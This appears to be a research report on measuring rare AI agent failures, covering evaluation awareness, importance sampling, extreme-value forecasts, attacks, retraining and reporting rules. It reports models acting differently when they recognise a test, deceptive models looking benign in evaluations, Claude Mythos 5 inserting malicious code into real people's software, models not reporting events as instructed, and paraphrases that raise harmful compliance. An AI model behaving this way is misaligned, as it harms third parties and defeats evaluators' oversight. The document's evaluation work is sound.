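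Newer models may be harder to check. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for test awareness with tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge model classified 43% of audit transcripts as cases where awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the system card barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the true rate of misbehaviour is slightly higher than the measured rate, many times higher, or lower.

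The usual worry is that the failure rate is higher in use than in tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear benign during an evaluation and behave differently after deployment. Tests can also overstate the failure rate if a model does something harmful because it has concluded that nothing is real. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software belonging to real people outside the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

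Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because an agent that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated could do the same in use. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised a test deserves less weight, unless the evaluator can show that recognising the test doesn't change the model's behaviour. Evaluators can check this by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing the event rates.

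### Drawing risky cases more often

Sampling from real use is a poor way to measure very rare events. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million. Importance sampling measures rarer events by testing more of the risky cases, then giving each one less weight to correct for the oversampling.

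Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in use, $q(x)$ its probability in the test, and $h(x)$ equal to 1 if the trial contains an event and 0 otherwise. After $n$ trials, the estimated rate in use is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose 1% of a coding agent's tasks involve passwords. The agent leaks a password in 2% of these and never causes harm in the other 99%, so its overall leak rate is 0.02%. An ordinary random sample of 10,000 tasks would contain about 2 leaks, too few for a useful estimate. The company instead makes half of the 10,000 tasks password tasks and sees about 100 leaks. Each leak has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The estimate is 100 × 0.02 / 10,000, which is the correct 0.02%, and its standard error is a tenth of that. An ordinary sample would need about 500,000 tasks to be as precise.

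The method fails badly if harm occurs on a kind of task the company hardly tested. Suppose 99% of the test tasks are password tasks and only 100 are ordinary, each with a weight of 0.99/0.01, or 99. If ordinary tasks cause harm 0.1% of the time, the true overall rate is about 0.12%. There is a 90% chance that none of the 100 ordinary tasks will cause harm in the test. The estimate will then be about 0.02%, a sixth of the true rate, with a misleadingly small standard error. If one ordinary task does cause harm, it adds 0.99 percentage points and makes the estimate more than eight times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, even though no single test comes close to the true rate.

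A wrong operational profile causes a different error. If the profile puts password tasks at 1% of use when they are really 3%, every leak gets a third of the weight it should have. If harm occurs only in password tasks, the company would report a rate of 0.02% when the true rate was 0.06%, and more testing wouldn't reveal the mistake.

In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, a company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial systems, recommends a defensive mixture, in which some of the test cases always come from ordinary operation. If half of them do, no weight can exceed 2, so one unexpected failure can't swamp the estimate in the same way. DNV describes two simulated cases, a car braking behind another and a drone holding its height. A statistical model predicts the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and the tester concentrates trials there.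 In both cases the upper bound on the failure probability was tighter than with ordinary sampling. DNV notes that the bound still depends on the simulator and on the assumed operating conditions.

A language model's rare failures can come from unusual replies as well as unusual prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most predictable answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

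Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the replies. They made an unsafe version of each model by weakening the internal signal associated with refusal, and sampled from that version. They then weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. Weakening the signal too far made the estimates worse, because the unsafe model then wrote harmful replies that the original would almost never write.

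The estimated probabilities depended heavily on wording. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would comply was 5 in a trillion. For one paraphrase, it was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. Nobody could check a probability as low as 5 in a trillion by ordinary sampling, but even if the estimates are only roughly right, a low probability for one prompt is weak evidence of how the model will respond when users ask in their own words.

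### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Importance sampling requires some idea of where the failures are. Extreme-value forecasting instead uses how close the test came to a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance that each test query elicits a harmful reply, even if the query hasn't done so yet. They then use the riskiest test queries to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be.

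If a query's chance of eliciting harm is $p$, its score is $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $S$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for the riskiest queries

$$\ln S = a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of $n$ queries should have a score near the point where $S = 1/n$, so its predicted score is $-(\ln n + b)/a$.

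Suppose about 1 query in 100 has at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of eliciting harm, and about 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The line through these two points gives the following forecasts.

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one elicits harm |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

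The forecast is sensitive to the measured points. If the second point had been 1 in 30,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 310.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts were wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. Most of these large errors must involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average logarithmic error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250.

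The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, against 72% for the simpler method, so its errors were more often on the cautious side. For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they counted any reply containing a key piece of information, and the average logarithmic error was only 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5.

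Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches, using importance sampling to measure the risk of each query and extreme-value theory to predict the worst risk among unseen queries. They took 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests and put 30% in a test set, and their predictions for the rest were accurate. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request would have had versions in both sets. The result is therefore good evidence that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, but weaker evidence that it works for new kinds of request.

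Nobody has checked such forecasts at the scale of billions of queries. Jones and colleagues' forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as their tests, and they assumed that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source.

### Failures that someone is trying to cause

An accidental failure has a rate because the customer isn't trying to cause it. If the mix of tasks and conditions stays the same, a coding agent that deletes the wrong file in 1 of 10,000 tasks this month will probably do so at about the same rate next month. Attackers deliberately choose inputs that cause failures, so the frequency of successful attacks depends on how many attackers there are, what they know and what they stand to gain.

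Suppose one phrase makes an agent reveal a customer's password, and people type it by accident in one of every million conversations. If someone posts the phrase online and people then type it in one of every 10,000 conversations, the failure rate rises a hundredfold without any change to the agent. Importance sampling can't correct for this because its weights require a known probability for each input in use, and an attacker can change that probability.

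Paraphrasing a request can greatly change the chance that a model complies. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3 in 10 million chance of complying with a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the most effective of 25 paraphrases had a 28% chance. People who used the original wording would almost never get a harmful answer, while an attacker who found the best paraphrase would need about four attempts.

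Some published rates mix the two kinds of failure. In OpenAI's simulation, the model can lie about tools to any user, but it produces most disallowed content only when a user asks for it. A forecast for disallowed content therefore assumes that users will ask for it as often and as cleverly as they did with the previous model. If users discover a new trick after the release, the forecast can be wrong even if the simulation was perfect.

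For accidents, a developer can report a rate per episode along with the operational profile. For attacks, it makes more sense to report the chance of success for a stated amount of effort, such as 2 successes in 20 independent campaigns by experts who each had ten hours and knew which safeguards were in place. Converting this into successful attacks per month requires a forecast of what attackers will do. The developer should state that forecast separately, because testing the agent provides almost no evidence for it.

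## Agents that change between and during measurements

A newly discovered trick can raise the failure rate of an unchanged agent, but developers also change agents by retraining them, rewriting their instructions and giving them new tools, sometimes halfway through a test. The rule of three assumes a constant event rate, so it needs to be applied carefully when the agent changes.

Suppose version C's developer updated it after 2,000 of its 3,000 clean episodes. If the event rates before and after the update were $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance of a completely clean test was about $e^{-(2{,}000p_1 + 1{,}000p_2)}$. Setting this to 5% gives

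$$2{,}000\,p_1 + 1{,}000\,p_2 \le 3.$$

The average rate over the test is still at most 0.1%. But if $p_1$ is zero, $p_2$ could be as high as 0.3%. Customers will use the updated agent, so the developer should report 0.3%, the bound from the last 1,000 episodes alone.

The first 2,000 episodes count toward the bound on $p_2$ only under an assumption that links the two rates. If we know that the update did not make the agent worse, then $p_2 \le p_1$, so $3{,}000\,p_2 \le 3$ and the bound is again 0.1%.

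### Carrying evidence from an old version to a new one

The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts evidence from past use only if it concerns an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict, because small changes rarely make a system drastically less reliable. Some regulators are more lenient. The US, for example, allows simplified approval of a medical device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

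Zhao and colleagues calculate how much old evidence is worth when an assessor is fairly sure, but not certain, that a new driverless car is no worse than the old one. They again use conservative Bayesian inference. In their starting case, 90% prior confidence in the old car and 69 million death-free miles were just enough to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The company needs these further death-free miles to show the same for the new car.

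| Confidence that the new car is no worse | Further death-free miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80% confidence, the new car needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. The assessor had a strong belief about the old car's design, but knows the new car only through a comparison that may be wrong.

More evidence from the old car can increase the number of miles the new car must drive. In the least favourable case, the 20% of doubt is assigned to the possibility that the old car is nearly perfect and the new one just misses the target. No number of death-free miles by the old car is evidence against this possibility. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, if the old car had driven 10 billion miles without a death, the new one would need about 260 million.

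### When the new system is certainly better

An assessor who is certain that a new system is no worse than the old one might use the old system's probability distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that this is optimistic once the new system has passed some tests, even though it gives the new system no credit for any improvement.

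Suppose the old system fails on either 1 in 100,000 demands or 1 in 100, with even odds, and the new system then handles 1,000 demands without a failure. If we use the old distribution as the prior for the new system, the test almost rules out the rate of 1 in 100, and the expected failure rate falls to about 1 in 96,000. But the new system might be better only in the bad case, failing on 1 in 1,000 demands instead of 1 in 100. That improvement would make a bad system harder to detect, because it would have a 37% chance of passing the test, and the expected failure rate after the test would be about 1 in 3,600.

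Littlewood and colleagues calculate the worst case for a more realistic prior, in which the old system's expected failure rate is 10 per 10,000 demands. The second column below shows the ordinary Bayesian result with the same prior.

| Demands without a failure | Expected failures per 10,000, old distribution as prior | Expected failures per 10,000, least favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
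| 1,000 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 1.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.089 | 0.263 |

After 100,000 failure-free demands, the shortcut understates the worst case by a factor of about three. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the new system is no worse, then with a similar prior, the worst-case expected failure rate never falls below about 1 per 10,000, however many tests the new system passes. This limit comes from the method's cautious starting point, and the assessor could remove it with some independent evidence about the new system.

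The confidence is the hardest input to justify. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified it. A developer of learning agents could start with its own update history. If 3 of its last 20 updates raised the event rate, claiming 99% confidence that the next one won't would be hard to defend.

### Reliability growth

Engineers often expect a system to improve during testing because they fix each fault they find. Reliability growth models, which the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) examines for US defence systems, estimate that improvement from the times of the failures. In the most common one, the expected number of failures by time $t$ is

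$$N(t) = \lambda t^{\beta},$$

so the failure rate at time $t$ is $\lambda\beta t^{\beta-1}$. If $\beta$ is 1, the rate is constant. If $\beta$ is below 1, failures become rarer.

NIST's *Duane plots* gives a worked example. A test lasted 1,500 hours, with failures at 33, 76, 145, 347, 555, 811, 1,212 and 1,499 hours. For $r$ failures at times $t_i$ in a test of length $T$, the estimate that NIST uses is

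$$\hat\beta = \frac{r-1}{\sum \ln(T/t_i)} = \frac{7}{12.42} = 0.563.$$

The fitted curve has to reach 8 failures at 1,500 hours, so $\lambda$ is $8/1{,}500^{0.563}$, or about 0.13. The failure rate at the end of the test is $\hat\beta r/T$, or one failure every 333 hours. Dividing 1,500 hours by 8 failures gives a lower figure, 188 hours per failure, because that average includes the early period when the system failed more often.

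However, eight failures are weak evidence of growth. The exact 95% interval for $\beta$ runs from 0.28 to 1.16, which includes 1. A system that never improved would show a pattern at least this favourable about 7% of the time.

The curve also falls smoothly, so it cannot represent a fix that adds a worse fault than the one it removes. Suppose the last update in NIST's example had raised the true rate to one failure every 50 hours, and the next failure came 50 hours later. Refitting the curve would lower the estimated time between failures from 333 hours to only about 270. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues warn against using growth trends to decide whether the latest version of a driverless car is safe.

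Retraining makes this problem worse, because correcting one behaviour can disturb others. Abouzahra (2026), in *Learning When to Withdraw*, fine-tuned small language models to suspend planned actions when the reasons for them no longer held. The four fine-tuned models made 46% to 86% of the withdrawals they should have made, compared with at most 6% for models without this training. But all four failed to report some illegitimate events they had been instructed to report.

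A growth trend can also track the wrong quantity. Human supervisors in driverless cars take over less often as the technology matures, and Zhao and colleagues found that growth models predicted Waymo's takeovers quite well. But a supervisor who trusts the car more may pay less attention and miss a dangerous situation, so fewer takeovers don't necessarily mean fewer hazards.

### Deleting failures that someone has fixed

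Deleting failures from the test record after fixing the faults that caused them can make an agent look safer than it is. For example, an agent with 1,000 faults, each causing a failure in one of every million episodes, would have an overall failure rate of 0.1%. A test of 10,000 episodes would find about 10 failures, nearly all from different faults. If the developer fixed 10 faults perfectly, the remaining 990 would still give a true failure rate of 0.099%. But if the developer also deleted the 10 failures and reported a clean test, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.03%, less than a third of the true rate.

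The claim is wrong even though every fix worked, because the failures were evidence about all the faults the agent might have, including those the test didn't trigger. To claim a bound of 0.03%, the developer needs to run the fixed version for 10,000 new episodes without a failure.

Engineers have tried a compromise called failure discounting, in which they subtract part of a past failure from the count each time the system passes more tests without repeating it. In *The Effect of Discounting Failures and Weighting Data* (1990), Woods simulated systems with five causes of failure over ten phases of testing. Discounting could make the reliability estimates too optimistic, especially in models that pooled the data from every phase. Waiting for at least five successful tests between discounts substantially reduced the problem. But this remedy doesn't work for rare failures, because five successful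 tests provide almost no evidence about a failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes.

### Harm while the agent is learning

An agent can also cause harm before it has a final policy to test. Safe reinforcement learning tries to limit harm both during and after training, so the field measures harm in each period separately. In this invented example, two warehouse robots learn by trial and error, and a collision with a shelf or a person counts as an event.

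| | Robot P | Robot Q |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Collisions during training | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Event rate of the final policy | 0.1% | 0.3% |

P has the safer final policy, perhaps because it explored more widely and learned more about what causes collisions. But it had 10,000 more collisions than Q while learning. It then has 2 fewer collisions per 1,000 episodes than Q, so it takes 5 million episodes of use to make up the difference. If both robots trained in simulation, nobody was hurt and P is the better choice. If they trained among people, a warehouse that will run only a million episodes would have fewer total collisions with Q.

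Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, established the practice of reporting both the average violation rate over all of training and the final policy's violations. Its 2023 successor, Safety-Gymnasium, added multi-agent tasks. More recent tests of robot models often omit violations during training. *SafeVLA-Bench*, for example, scores finished policies, so its rates correspond to the last row of the table.

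The distinction also matters for language-model agents, since they may train with tools that can reach real systems. An agent that keeps learning while people use it has no final policy, so its developer can report only the events in a stated period and the rate at the end of that period.

### One trained agent or a training method

Showing that one agent is safer does not show that its training method makes agents safer. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so repeating it produces agents with different event rates. Testing a single checkpoint (a saved copy of a model from one training run) on more tasks gives a more precise rate for that checkpoint, but does not measure how much the rate varies between runs.

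If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true event rate between training runs, and an evaluator tests $R$ runs on $m$ independent tasks each, the variance of the estimated average rate is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Rm}.$$

Suppose the method gives an average event rate of 0.3%, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.15 percentage points.

| Training runs | Tasks per run | Standard error for the method's average rate |
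|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.16 points |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.15 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.09 points |

Testing a single checkpoint on a hundred times more tasks barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 10,000 tasks over five runs nearly halves it. The evaluator also can't estimate $\sigma$ from only one run.

Abouzahra trained four versions of a model, one run each, to compare two sets of training examples. The model trained on the original set wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had a valid justification, while the three trained on an enriched set each wrongly withdrew none or one. Abouzahra calculated intervals for other comparisons by resampling the test cases, and states that they cover variation between cases but not between training runs. Even a large gap between two checkpoints therefore doesn't show how reliably retraining on the same examples would reproduce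 it. The similar results from the three models trained on the enriched set are mildly reassuring, although their system prompts differed and the original set had only one run.

Developers need to know $\sigma$ if they expect the improvement to carry over to the next model, but a customer who will use one particular checkpoint doesn't.

### Drift within a deployment

Event rates can also change while one model is in use, because users bring new tasks and developers adjust the instructions and tools. In a study of how well replayed conversations predict misbehaviour in ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues compared the variation in weekly misbehaviour rates within each model's deployment with the changes from one model to the next. For the median category, the rate varied more within a deployment than between adjacent ones. Above the 75th percentile, it varied more between deployments, so the largest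 changes came with new models.

OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives) during these deployments, so some of the drift came from deliberate changes. Some of it was probably due to chance. The study sampled about 200,000 conversations from seven weeks of GPT-5.2's deployment, or roughly 27,000 a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice in a weekly sample.

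Comparing the old model's last week with the new model's first week could easily make drift look like an improvement. A developer can avoid this by running both versions over the same weeks and assigning users to them at random. If that isn't possible, weekly rates from several weeks before and after the release at least show how much change is normal. Williams and colleagues also suggest basing forecasts on the most recent conversations, which are likely to resemble those the new model will receive.

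### Looking at the results more than once

Developers usually look at the results before a test ends. An ordinary 95% bound allows a 5% chance of error at one sample size chosen in advance. If the developer checks repeatedly and stops at the first favourable result, each check adds to the chance of error.

Suppose an agent's true failure rate is just above 0.1%, and its developer wants to claim that the rate is below 0.1%. The developer plans to stop after about 3,000 episodes if there have been no failures. If there has been one, the developer continues until the ordinary upper bound for one failure falls below 0.1%, at about 4,700 episodes, and follows the same rule for each further failure.

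| Failures so far | Episodes for an ordinary bound of 0.1% | Chance of a false claim by then | Episodes for a bound valid at every look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 5.0% | 3,300 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 7.6% | 5,900 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 9.4% | 8,400 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 10.8% | 11,000 |

The chance of a false claim more than doubles by the fourth possible stopping point. If the true rate were exactly 0.1% and testing continued indefinitely, a false claim would be certain to occur eventually.

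The last column uses an anytime-valid bound, which keeps the total chance of error at or below 5% however often the developer looks. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who starts with \$1 and bets against the hypothesis that the rate is 0.1% or higher. Before the test, the gambler picks an alternative rate, here 0.01%. Each episode multiplies the stake by the probability of its result under the alternative, divided by its probability at 0.1%:

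- A clean episode multiplies the stake by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009.
- A failure multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1.

If the true rate is 0.1%, the expected stake after the next episode is 0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1 times the current stake, so the game is fair. At any higher rate, the gambler loses on average. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts such a game with \$1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching \$20. The developer can therefore stop whenever the stake reaches \$20 and claim a rate below 0.1%. Each failure divides the stake by ten, and it takes about 2,560 clean episodes to recover the loss. The developer can also run the same game against every possible rate and rule out those for which the stake has reached \$20. This gives an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks the results.

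The rule of three is the special case in which the gambler bets everything on there being no failures. The stake reaches \$20 after about 3,000 clean episodes, but a single failure permanently reduces it to zero. A developer can therefore check a clean run as often as they like and still use $3/n$, provided they abandon the claim at the first failure.

A developer that knows how many times it will look at the data can instead apply the Bonferroni adjustment to the looks. With five looks, the zero-event bound is about $4.6/n$ at each look.

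Anytime-valid bounds hold no matter when the test stops, but they don't account for changes in the agent. If the event rate drifts during the test, reaching \$20 is evidence only that the rate was below 0.1% at some point. To support a claim about the latest version alone, the gambler has to start again with \$1 after each update.

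## Reporting rules from medicine and reliability engineering

An upper bound that allows for updates and repeated looks at the data helps readers only if the developer also reports which version it tested, when the test stopped and how many events occurred. Medical researchers and reliability engineers have rules for reporting such details, and most of these rules apply to learning agents with some adjustment.

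### Rules from clinical trials

CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised trials, first appeared in 1996, and its latest version is a 30-item checklist. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, stress that the checklist is not a measure of quality. The report of a badly designed trial can comply by describing the trial's faults.

Under item 26, researchers should report, for each main outcome, the number of participants analysed in each group, the number with available data, and each group's result. They should also give the estimated effect and its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. For yes-or-no outcomes, they should report both the absolute and the relative effect. A developer following this rule couldn't publish only the more flattering of the two.

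The number of episodes with usable data matters for agents too, because some episodes crash and some graders can't reach a verdict. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) follows the rule that "an abstention is not a no-harm" and reports how many cases each grader ruled on. Suppose a grader finds 3 events in 8,000 of version B's episodes and reaches no verdict on the other 2,000. Reporting 3 in 10,000 would assume that none of those 2,000 contained an event, but if 1% of them did, the true count would be 23.

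CONSORT 2025 also includes parts of an earlier extension on harms. Researchers should explain how they defined and looked for harms, and report all harms or unintended events in each group. A similar rule for agents would stop a developer from reporting five categories of harm that improved and omitting a sixth that got worse. But "all harms" is a harder standard to meet for agents than for drugs, because most harms in a drug trial happen to participants, whom doctors can examine, while an agent can break into the systems of a company that never notices. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) points out that even drug studies may define harms less precisely than benefits.

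Under three further items on planning, researchers should report where they registered the trial, where readers can find the protocol and analysis plan, and what they changed after the trial began. Without a registered plan, a developer could look at the results and then choose the event definition, comparator or stopping point that gave the best one. Because OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance, readers can tell that its main hypothesis failed.

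Registration suits agents less well when the important failures are ones nobody predicted. An evaluator can solve this by reporting those failures and labelling them exploratory. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by agents, for example, labelled a set of runs exploratory in advance and excluded them from its main totals. A public plan could also reveal the test tasks, and a developer might then train on them. To prevent this, an evaluator can keep the tasks private and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the task file that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.

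### Frequency bands on drug labels

Drug labels in the EU sort side effects into five frequency bands. *Adverse Drug Reactions in Summaries of Product Characteristics and Patient Information Leaflets*, from the Croatian medicines agency HALMED, attributes the scheme to CIOMS III, an international working group. The last column below uses the rule of three to give the number of trials without an event needed to show with 95% confidence that a rate is no higher than the top of the band.

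| Label | Share of patients affected | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | – |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Very rare | Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Doctors sometimes report a side effect that never appeared in any trial. Under the European Commission's labelling guideline, the company then bases the frequency on the label on an upper bound of $3/X$, where $X$ is the number of people in all the studies that could have detected the side effect. If 3,600 people took the drug without the side effect, the bound is 1 in 1,200, so the company lists it as "rare" and can't call it "very rare" merely because it never occurred in the trials.

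The same rule would work for an agent. Suppose version C of the coding agent had 3,000 clean test episodes, and a customer then reports that it leaked a password. The bound on the leak rate is 1 in 1,000 episodes, on the border between "uncommon" and "rare". To call such leaks "very rare", the company would have needed more than 30,000 clean episodes.

The guideline also bans general reassurances, such as "well tolerated", and statements that a drug lacks a particular side effect. When sources disagree about how often a side effect occurs, the company normally reports the highest frequency. A similar ban on reassurance in system cards would exclude "our safest model yet" as a description of test results.

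The bands fit agents badly because they count patients, who usually take a drug for a limited period, whereas a customer may run an agent thousands of times. An event in 1 of every 20,000 episodes would count as "very rare", but it would happen 1,000 times in a month with 20 million episodes. A label for an agent would need to state the unit and the expected number of events as well as the band. The guideline also bases the bands on each drug's own rate, not on a comparison with a placebo. That suits a label, but a claim of improvement also needs the comparison rate.

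### Rules from reliability engineering

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes an international standard that defines reliability as the ability to perform "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". A reliability figure therefore has no clear meaning until someone defines a failure, the exposure and the conditions. Because engineers usually estimate the figure from a limited test, it also needs a confidence level.

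| Rule | Error it prevents | Difficulty with learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Define a failure before the test | Reclassifying awkward failures afterwards | Agents misbehave in ways nobody listed |
| State the operating conditions | Applying a rate to work the test left out | Users bring new tasks and developers add tools |
| Give failures with exposure | Comparing incident lists of unknown coverage | Exposure on an old version may not count for the new one |
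| Give a confidence level for every demonstrated rate | Reading no failures as a rate of zero | Related prompts make trials dependent |

*No Task Fails Every Time* follows the last rule well. It reports 208 runs of one model across 20 tasks, and the model caused damage on three of the tasks. For a task with no damage in 8 runs, the results table lists a 95% interval of 0% to 36.9% beside "no damage observed", so readers can see that 8 runs are far too few to call the task safe.

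IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, each with a target band for failures. The bands are in failures per demand for functions needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and in dangerous failures per hour for functions needed more often or continuously. The table adds the amount of failure-free testing needed to show with 95% confidence that a system is below the top of each band.

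| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 3 million (342 years) |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 30 million (3,420 years) |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 300 million (34,200 years) |

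The bands require developers to choose a target before the test, which matters because a target chosen afterwards tends to be one the system has already met. The bands are also wide enough that developers don't have to state a rate to two decimal places.

However, the levels apply to a safety function, such as a shutdown system, not to the machine it protects. A developer could assign a level to a coding agent's sandbox or permission check, but not to the agent itself. For software, the standard also relies mostly on prescribed development methods. Many of these assume that engineers can check the code against a detailed specification, which a learned policy doesn't have.

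Using the wrong scale can also make a weak safeguard look excellent. Suppose a permission check wrongly allows 1 in 20,000 risky requests, which puts it in level 4 on the per-demand scale. If it receives 1,000 risky requests an hour, it fails about once every 20 hours, or 0.05 times an hour. The hourly scale applies here because the check is in constant use, and this failure rate is 5,000 times that scale's limit for level 1.

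### Kaur's template and audit

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for AI red-team tests that find no harm. A developer would fill it in for each category of harm and each model. Many of the fields are familiar, such as the trial unit, the exact counts, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between trials, and the upper bounds with and without clustering. Others cover how well the test separates safe models from unsafe ones and how closely its prompts resemble real use.

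In one field of the report, the developer states which claim the result supports. For example, a run of AdvBench's 520 prompts with no harmful outputs supports a tenfold shift in the odds toward the lower rate when the developer is comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, but only an upper bound of about 1 in 174 on the harm rate when the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%. Reporting only "no harmful outputs" would be accurate in both cases, but readers would have to guess how much the test could show.

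Laboratories already have the data for the counts in the template, but they usually need extra testing for two other fields, an attack's success rate against acceptable models and a model's resistance to new families of attack. Kaur is therefore too optimistic in arguing that none of the fields requires new data.

The template also has no fields for a comparator, the grader's error rates or the share of legitimate tasks completed. A claim that version B is safer than version A needs all three, though a description of a single clean test doesn't need a comparator.

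Kaur reviewed nine developer documents, including reports on GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini and Llama 3. Only one measured outcome in them, probably the count of flagged prompts for Claude 2, had a harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. The review is preliminary, and Kaur plans to publish the full audit separately. The newest document dates from May 2025, so the finding doesn't describe current practice. OpenAI's more recent card for GPT-6 Astra gives exact counts for some comparisons but not others.

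### Current guidance for AI evaluations

Official guidance on AI evaluations is recent, mostly voluntary and mainly about capabilities. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft called NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary practices for automated tests of language models and agents. According to Princeton University, it covers statistical uncertainty, the sharing of item-level results and transcripts, and suitably qualified claims. These topics overlap with much of CONSORT item 26.

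The Princeton researchers want the draft to also cover the severity of failures and the variation between repeated runs. An average failure rate of 30% could describe an agent that always fails on the same tasks or one that may fail on any task. A developer can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. This guidance recommends using the same grader for every model in a comparison and checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. But it does not cover red-team tests, tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or the interpretation of results. A claim that an agent misbehaves 90% less often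 therefore falls almost entirely outside its scope.

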